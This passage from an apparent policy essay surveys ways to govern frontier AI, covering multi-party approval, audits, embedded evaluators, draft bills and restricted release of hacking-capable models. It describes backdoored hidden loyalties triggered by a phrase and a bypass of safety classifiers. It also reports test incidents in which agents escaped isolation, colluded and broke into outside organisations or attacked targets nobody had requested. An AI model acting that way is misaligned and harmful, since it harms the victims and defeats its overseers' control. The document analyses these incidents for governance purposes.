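China might slow down somewhat even without an agreement, because its laboratories would gain less from distillation if American models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He says this would give American companies time to be careful. But China has less reason to join an agreement with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

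Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, would rather negotiate. WKAR reports that she wants the United States and China to stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that the leading systems will not escape human control. Her proposal is close to Barnett and Scher's halt and would have the same problem with cheating. Amodei would accept an agreement with China only if the United States could be certain of detecting violations, or if the limits were loose enough that a violation would not threaten US survival. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

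At home, Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The companies have made only voluntary promises, in the White House accord, but the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. It lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They want Congress to create an expert agency instead, with duties that include safety testing and encouraging competition. Until Congress acts, a president who calls the danger a hoax can still decide which models to hold back, case by case and largely in private.

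## Proposals to divide control among several parties

Supporters of divided control accept that the most dangerous AI systems should exist in only a few guarded places, but they want to spread authority over those systems so that whoever guards them cannot decide alone what is done with them. A bank does something similar when it gives two employees different keys to one vault.

### Whether the choice is a false one

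Asawa and Gonzalez, who think nobody has to choose between unsafe AI and concentrated power, contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Governments kept the details of bombs secret, but independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and argue with officials. With AI, fewer and fewer people outside the laboratories know how the best systems work, so a senator who wants to regulate the laboratories has to ask them for advice.

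Asawa and Gonzalez propose public research institutions that would work at the frontier themselves, train independent experts and advise governments, with permanent funding from governments, companies and philanthropists. They admit that the AI laboratories arguably began with much the same purpose, and changed when research became so expensive that they needed investors. Research is far more expensive now. Matching Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 would cost about $40 billion a year, well over NASA's budget. An institution that only studied companies' models would need much less money, but it would depend on the companies for access.

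The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies how large groups can make decisions about technology, thinks better ways of making collective decisions could secure progress, participation and safety together. It describes a trilemma in which people tend to assume they must give up one of the three. Racing between companies sacrifices safety, rule by a few experts sacrifices participation, and a halt sacrifices progress.

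Being allowed to use a chatbot is a much weaker form of participation than voting on what its developer may build. Most proposals for dividing control give a say to judges, auditors and officials, so the public participates only through them.

### Approval by several parties

The most direct way to divide the power to use AI is to require several people's consent for sensitive uses. Forethought suggests two versions for autonomous weapons. In one, each officer commands only a small group of weapons, so a general who wants to use the whole force needs those officers to cooperate. In the other, a large force can act together, but only after several people approve the order, and a court might be able to veto it. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives could require more approvals.

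Either version fails if the approvers all depend on one person. Requiring five signatures does little if the president can dismiss anyone who refuses to sign. An executive could also bypass the approval system by obtaining a copy of the model without safeguards, which he could use without anyone's consent. Forethought proposes requiring several people to approve access to such copies and recording their use, or not creating them at all. But laboratory staff routinely retrain models for research, and any retraining could remove the safeguards.

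### A laboratory, a government and an auditor

Suppose an army wants to use a laboratory's AI to direct a thousand armed drones. Three parties must consider each order. The laboratory decides whether the AI is fit for the task, the government decides whether the attack is necessary, and a court-appointed auditor decides whether the order is lawful. Assume that each honest party makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others, while a captured party does whatever its captor wants.

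| | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| An abusive order goes ahead when all three are honest | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| An abusive order goes ahead when one is captured | 1% | 19% |
| An abusive order goes ahead when two collude | 10% | 100% |
| A justified order fails when all three are honest | 27% | 2.8% |
| A justified order fails when an enemy has captured one | 100% | 19% |

Requiring all three signatures is much better at preventing abuse, but it lets a foreign spy disarm the country by blackmailing the auditor. Requiring any two avoids that but lets two colluding parties do as they like. If the president wants to abuse the drones, he already controls the government's signature and needs only one more under the two-signature rule.

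The risk also depends on which two parties collude. The laboratory and the auditor can block an attack, but they have no army. The government and the auditor can sign an unlawful order and threaten the laboratory's director with prison if she refuses. The government and the laboratory are the most dangerous pair because together they have the drones and the AI. They could install a copy of the AI that doesn't require the auditor's signature, so the 10% in the table is optimistic unless the auditor can inspect the drones and warn the court or the public.

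Suppose enemy missiles will land in an hour. The auditor is asleep, and the laboratory's director wants to consult her engineers. Faster communication would help. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to top American officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even at that speed, a warning could take most of the hour to arrive, leaving little time for a decision.

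The three parties could instead agree in advance on what the AI may do without new signatures, such as shooting down missiles over the country's own territory. They could also keep deputies on call day and night. Letting the government act alone in an emergency and answer to the others afterwards would be riskier, because a president who planned a coup would declare an emergency. Advance permission is safer as long as it covers only actions that would be useless against a parliament.

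### Sharing access with rivals

Another way to divide the power to use AI is to give rival institutions access to the same system. Forethought proposes varying who gets access according to what the system can do. Under its proposal, the public would usually get AI that is good at political strategy. If that is too dangerous, the opposition, auditors, journalists and foreign officials would still get whatever the head of state has. AI that can hack would go first to the people who protect important computers. Only a few people would have AI that can design weapons, and several government bodies would oversee them.

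Equal access to a model does not give people equal power, because a president who can run a million copies has a large advantage over an opposition leader who can afford ten. Each new user might also leak what the system reveals. Rival parties may agree to keep the best AI from newcomers who threaten them both.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Audits limit the power to build AI because they let people other than the builder know what it has built. Suppose a few hundred of a model's ten million training examples teach it to obey the laboratory's director whenever he uses a certain phrase. An auditor would probably never hit on the phrase by talking to the finished model, but might find the examples in an afternoon by searching the training data. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training data, the code and its change history, and the model's internals.

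The auditors could then record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The army could check the fingerprint to make sure it was installing the model the auditors had examined. Forethought would also split the development work between human teams, so that no team controlled every stage.

A fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the model since the audit. If the auditors missed a hidden loyalty, the army would install the model anyway, trusting the audit. The problem is worst in a single project with a large lead, because its own AI might be the only one good enough to audit the next model, and could have the same loyalty.

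### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

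UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an arrangement that gives the researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports. It may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and model design details, but METR may disclose what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

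Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such business ties. If an Accenture team found a serious fault, it would have to criticise Anthropic, its employer's business partner.

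OpenAI's version is more restrictive. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

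In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House commitments and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of inspectors, whose methods have had decades to develop. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

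Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests weighting each hour of testing by how much of the model the tester can see. An hour with access to the model's weights and internal workings would count in full, and an hour spent only sending it questions would count as a fifth of an hour. Mehta chose these values for illustration and has not tested them.

Embedded evaluators hold none of the four powers. They can discover that a model is trying to escape, but they cannot switch it off. Mehta, who regards discovering a risk and acting on it as separate problems, proposes that evaluators report to a public coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of experts independent of the laboratory, with a plan already prepared. He suggests two existing US government bodies as coordinator, but neither has the authority to demand reports of AI incidents or enforce a response.

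### AI systems that refuse

A developer can also train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might. This limits what even the people who control the AI can do with it. Forethought wants models to follow the law, refuse to insert hidden loyalties into other models, and alert several independent parties if someone asks for help seizing power. It also wants autonomous weapons to have a human-controlled off switch that works even if the AI does not cooperate.

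Many steps towards a coup look like ordinary work. A researcher who studies how to detect hidden loyalties may have to create some. A plotter could divide his plan into many requests, each innocent by itself. Forethought suggests allowing such work but keeping records that people would later compare with each employee's duties. If a model refuses too much legitimate work, its users will press the company to weaken its safeguards, and a plotter could add to that pressure.

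Whoever decides what an AI refuses to do also gains some power to set the rules. If one company supplied most of a government's AI, its staff could decide which policies officials were able to carry out. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and companies. It argues that these systems have enough influence to need a place in a system of checks and balances, but doesn't claim that they are persons. The checks would have to restrain the AI as well, so that a weapon could protect liberty by refusing to fire on protesters but could not refuse a lawful order to shut down.

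### Several suppliers

Governments can buy military AI from several companies to divide the power to build and hold it. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its drones. If an army has one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all its drones are disloyal. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the drones, there is a 19% chance that at least a quarter are disloyal, but only about a 0.05% chance that at least three quarters are.

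The army therefore accepts a greater chance that some drones are disloyal in return for a much smaller chance that most are. This is worthwhile only if the loyal drones would fight back, because a quarter of an army might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The suppliers also have to be independent of one another. Forethought warns that if four manufacturers used one laboratory's AI to design and pilot their drones, that laboratory could compromise all the drones.

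### Votes in an international project

An international project could divide the power to set rules by giving each member a share of the votes. For example, the United States might have 40% of the votes and four partners 15% each. Under a simple majority rule, the United States would need only one partner to win, but the four partners could outvote it together. A two-thirds rule would protect the partners better, because the United States would need to persuade two of them. But the partners could no longer overrule the United States, because they would have only 60% of the votes between them.

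The project could require more votes to start training a model than to stop it. For example, if starting required two-thirds of the votes and stopping required only 30%, any two partners could halt training they thought dangerous. Two partners could also halt the training of a safe model to extract money from the rest.

These proposals assume that the losing side obeys. If the data centres are in Texas, the American government can send soldiers to take them over, and its partners can only protest. Putting some essential equipment in each country would give the partners more leverage but would also give spies more targets.

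### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of overseeing these arrangements.

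Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. One company could let METR read almost everything for a year while another hired a consultant for a week, and both could claim to have kept their word. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which may narrow such differences. But they keep all their power to build, hold and use AI, and they write most of the rules for checking themselves.

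### Bills and state laws

Several bills would make outside checks legally binding. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations.

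The bill's strictest duties would apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, these companies would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety plans were good enough, including for models they used only internally. The newsletter warns that a handful of licensed assessors could become gatekeepers, because a company might run out of money while waiting for one. The bill would require yearly checks for a shortage of assessors.

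Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would license the assessors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore divide the job of judging safety, but the secretary could put pressure on a company through both licensing and suspension. Courts could review the emergency orders to a limited extent.

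Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to the example of the three signatures. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent danger. Only that department could try to stop the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

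Involving a judge would make it harder for a president to punish a company by banning its product, but a model that was copying itself across the internet could do a lot of damage in 72 hours. Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. This would probably be faster, but it would depend more on one official's judgement.

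Senators were also discussing a broader law in September. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says the commerce secretary might be able to send government auditors to test products. Trump suggested that existing powers were enough.

None of these bills had become law by 1 December. Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it. The original would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Her version would override only weaker state laws, and would add audits of AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Anthropic supported the Illinois law, SB 315, as one of several that make developers more open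 about their safety procedures and tests.

### Safeguards against the government

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that such openness is no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass a safety test before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those four dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

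He would also restrict the government. A court or legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, or developers might train the weapons to respond to lawful oversight, or both. He would ban governments from using fully autonomous weapons at home. That ban is easier to check than a rule against unlawful orders, because nobody has to interpret the constitution after the weapons have been deployed.

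Amodei would also close the loophole that lets American agencies buy personal data people have shared with private companies. With AI, an agency could combine millions of phone records to work out who attended a protest and what they believe. He would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A shopkeeper accused of tax fraud, for example, could use it to answer the tax office's AI. Such access would not help people whom an agency watched in secret, because they would not know they had anything to answer.

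Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies." He recommends regulating companies and further separating powers within them. His example of such separation is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic designed the trust itself, so the trust is weaker evidence of restraint than a law would be.

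### When the holder needs nobody's cooperation

The most serious objection to divided control is that refusing to cooperate stops whoever holds the AI only while they need that cooperation. A ruler with a loyal robot army, for example, could ignore an auditor who withheld her signature, as well as the judge who appointed her and the parliament that wrote the law.

Forethought expects its safeguards to help, even though a determined leader might remove many of them. Some can't be removed by any one person, such as contract terms that a supplier enforces through its technology. But all the safeguards have to be in place before AI can replace the people who could object.

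The objection is therefore strongest against checks that consist only of a right to be consulted, and weaker when the other parties have chips, soldiers or comparable AI of their own. So it is hard to keep dangerous AI in one place while spreading authority over it, because the other parties may need some of the same power to enforce their authority. If there has to be a single project, Forethought proposes letting several organisations sell access to the project's models, and having the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries oversee it.

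Allied oversight has failed in this way before. Forethought mentions the 1943 Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries. Under it, Britain and the United States each promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without the other's consent. By 1948 the United States had its own bombs and no longer needed much British help, and Britain, which wanted American technical information, gave up its veto.

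## What restricted release has achieved so far

Most proposals to concentrate or divide control over frontier AI assume that someone can keep a dangerous ability from everyone else. AI companies tried this in 2026 through restricted release, which means giving a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to selected users. The longest trial so far began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April because it was so good at hacking.

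### Who got Mythos Preview

In its announcement of 7 April, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic warned that others would soon have these abilities, perhaps including people who would not handle them safely. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it wanted to give software makers time to fix their products first.

Anthropic chose which organisations got access. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

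Anthropic's choices about who got access left some odd gaps. In April the National Security Agency was using the model, although the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Next Web noted that the launch list included no European bank. EU officials pressed for access, and Banking Exchange reports that a Dutch member of the European Parliament, Kim van Sparrentak, found it "extremely worrying" that Anthropic would miss a hearing about the model. But Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, which was also left out, said everyone was trying to get in but it was right to limit access for now, according to London South East.

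The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Security was reportedly one reason. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports another: Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the additional companies without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic said computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If these reports are right, officials wanted to keep other defenders out partly to protect the government's own use of the model.

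About a month later, Anthropic added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these organisations work in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most of the 150, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

According to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, a small group of outsiders had by then been using Mythos Preview since its release, helped by a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly did not use it for attacks, but a criminal gang with the same contact might have. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so that year would rise from about 40% with 50 organisations to 87% with 200. However, this group had only accessed a service and had not stolen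 the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

### What the defenders found

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to the company's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which helps run a large part of the internet, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

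Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help criminals. VulnCheck, a security company, complained that Anthropic had claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws while its public list of fixed ones had stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so people can later confirm that it has not changed the details.

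The evidence is better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in such software as serious. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had rated them.

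Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. The table compares figures from Anthropic's website in May with those Anthropic (2026) published there in November. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the site that month. Both sets cover open-source flaws of every severity, including some that other Claude models found.

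| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still open tripled. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it expected many more fixes soon. By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws it had reported by May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

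Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. It also sent nearly two-thirds of the reports without an independent check, so some of the flaws may not exist. But several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they cannot keep up.

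This backlog is also dangerous because it contains descriptions of several thousand flaws that may still be exploitable, which a spy agency would want to steal from Anthropic. Restricted release was supposed to keep a flaw-finding tool from attackers, but it has also created a stock of secrets that the trusted group has to guard.

### From guarded models to guarded functions

Anthropic first withheld all of Mythos Preview, including its abilities unrelated to hacking. On 9 June it took a less restrictive approach and released one new model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which used smaller AI systems called classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests. A few Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

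OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it named on 1 September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, first to selected organisations and then more widely. It also planned to give more defenders access to the restricted functions.

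Restricting some of a model's functions limits users' liberty much less than withholding the model. A teacher or an accountant loses almost nothing, though programmers lose more. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked only obviously dangerous requests would miss some attacks.

Applying for access to the restricted versions has also become easier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes through which security teams and biologists can request the model. The model costs $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), whereas Mythos Preview cost $25. Anthropic still decides who passes the checks. It has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools for defence, which is about a thousand times as many as Glasswing had in June.

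### Why the government suspended Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards appears to have prompted the letter. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

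Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including one of its own smaller, older models. If so, the suspension kept almost nothing from criminals. But it left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the government restored access for some American organisations on 26 June.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play down the danger. The government may also have known things it did not share. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, it is unclear how much an alleged link to China or pressure from competitors influenced the outcome.

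The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option to bring the controls back.

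The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models early. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Altman complained that the process was not "optimal". Anthropic objected that the order lacked the fair and transparent legal procedure it wanted for blocking models. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

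The episode also showed that there are no agreed rules for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a trick by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. A government using such a system might have asked for a fix without cutting off access for hundreds of millions of people.

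### How long exclusion lasts

How long a restricted release excludes people depends on whom it is meant to exclude. Rival companies caught up with Mythos Preview quickly. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI may already have had one. *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, a second-hand account from Developments Today, reports that GPT-5.5 had comparable hacking ability in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-5.5 was publicly available by 12 June, less than ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, a criminal would still have had to get past GPT-5.5's own safeguards.

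Open-weight models take longer to catch up, but they matter more to criminals because users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The newer range is based on only two models' hacking ability, so the gap may differ in biology or for the next generation of models.

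A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose arrival helped prompt the Open Weights letter, slightly before that, on 16 July, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and its American equivalent, found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. According to The Decoder, it was still the best open-weight model the institutes had tested, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

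Kimi K3 therefore gives some support to both sides. Exclusion was still working in July, since nobody could yet download the models that were best at hacking. But anyone with the hardware could soon run a model that was better at hacking than any earlier open model and would not refuse requests.

These estimates could be too short for a restricted model. They start at a closed model's release, and a company may have used the model internally for months before that. Developers who rely on distillation may also find it harder to copy a model that only 200 organisations can query. But a thief who stole the weights could end the exclusion in a day.

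### What a defender can do in four months

Four months is enough time for a company to fix serious flaws if it controls its own software and acts at once. A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to fix on average. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. The process takes about two months, which leaves another two to look for more flaws.

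Defenders don't necessarily need the best model to fix flaws. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Open-source maintainers had fixed less than a third as many by November, even though Anthropic had given them reports from a stronger model. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes often depend on volunteers who must follow a longer process. If so, paying more people to fix flaws could improve security more than letting more organisations use Mythos.

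Four months is much less useful to an organisation that depends on other people's repairs. Frank Elderson, a banking supervisor at the European Central Bank, said attackers can now work out the original flaw from a published fix within 30 minutes, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. If a bank takes a month to test and install each update, every fix its supplier publishes puts the bank in more danger for that month, unless it has other protection. Elderson called it unfortunate that most large eurozone banks had no access to Mythos, but faster updates might help them more than access would.

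Some useful defences need no fixes. A hospital can close connections it doesn't use, keep records that show when someone has broken in, and require staff to confirm each login on a second device. These steps would still work against flaws that nobody has found.

Nobody can say how many attacks the restricted release of Mythos Preview prevented, because nobody knows what criminals would have done with it in April. The clearest benefit is that some widely used programs had fewer flaws when similar models became available to everyone than they would have had otherwise. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. The same head start will therefore probably help less next time, unless defenders get faster at making and installing fixes.

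### When the trusted holders' own systems broke in

Restricted release is based on the assumption that the danger comes mainly from outsiders, but in the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

In the larger incident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

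Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack against it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days later.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from the public because criminals might use it to break into computers. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Mythos 5 and two of its other models had broken into three organisations during its own badly configured tests, which went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

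In these incidents, the agents did things their operators had not intended, and the operators took days or longer to find out. The companies could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, so the incidents were not a full loss of control. Both companies later paused some of their riskier work, and the incidents added to the calls to slow down.

The newest models may be more likely to attack targets without being asked. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside the exercise, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. No real organisation was attacked, and the released version has its safeguards on. But developers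 often test models with the safeguards off, so a small group of insiders may be working with a model at its most dangerous.

Someone who favours few holders could argue that if two of the world's best-funded laboratories made these mistakes, a hundred smaller ones would make more. Because OpenAI ran all the agents itself, it could stop them and let METR study their messages. If a stranger had run an open-weight model on rented computers, investigators might never have found out who was responsible.

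An opponent could answer that these two laboratories are among the most likely to run a single project. They made similar mistakes within a few months of each other, which suggests that leading developers share some weaknesses that merging them would not necessarily remove. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was an independent organisation with its own defences. If a single project made such a mistake inside its own secret network, there might be no outside victim to raise the alarm.

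On this evidence, the trusted holders were fairly reliable at keeping the strongest hacking functions from the public, but less reliable at controlling the systems themselves. Restricting customers' access alone would not have prevented any of these break-ins. Stricter isolation during tests might have, and it would be just as necessary with one laboratory as with ten.

### What hacking cannot show about other dangers

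Restricted release is easier to justify as a defense against hacking than against most other dangers, because software fixes spread much faster than vaccines or air filters. If an open-weight model could help design a pandemic virus four months after a closed one, defenders would have had far too little time. Restrictions would have to last for years to be as useful as they are against hacking.

Exclusion might work better in biology than in hacking, because a hacker needs little more than a computer, while someone making a virus also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Companies that sell DNA can refuse suspicious orders even after a model has become public. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for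 novel chemical or biological weapons. AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking, but nobody has done the same for this ability.

A failed restriction on biology would also take longer to discover. Criminals attack computers every day, so a new hacking tool would probably leave signs within weeks. Biological attacks are so rare that several years could pass after a leak without one, and officials might conclude that their restrictions were working when nobody had yet tried to get around them.

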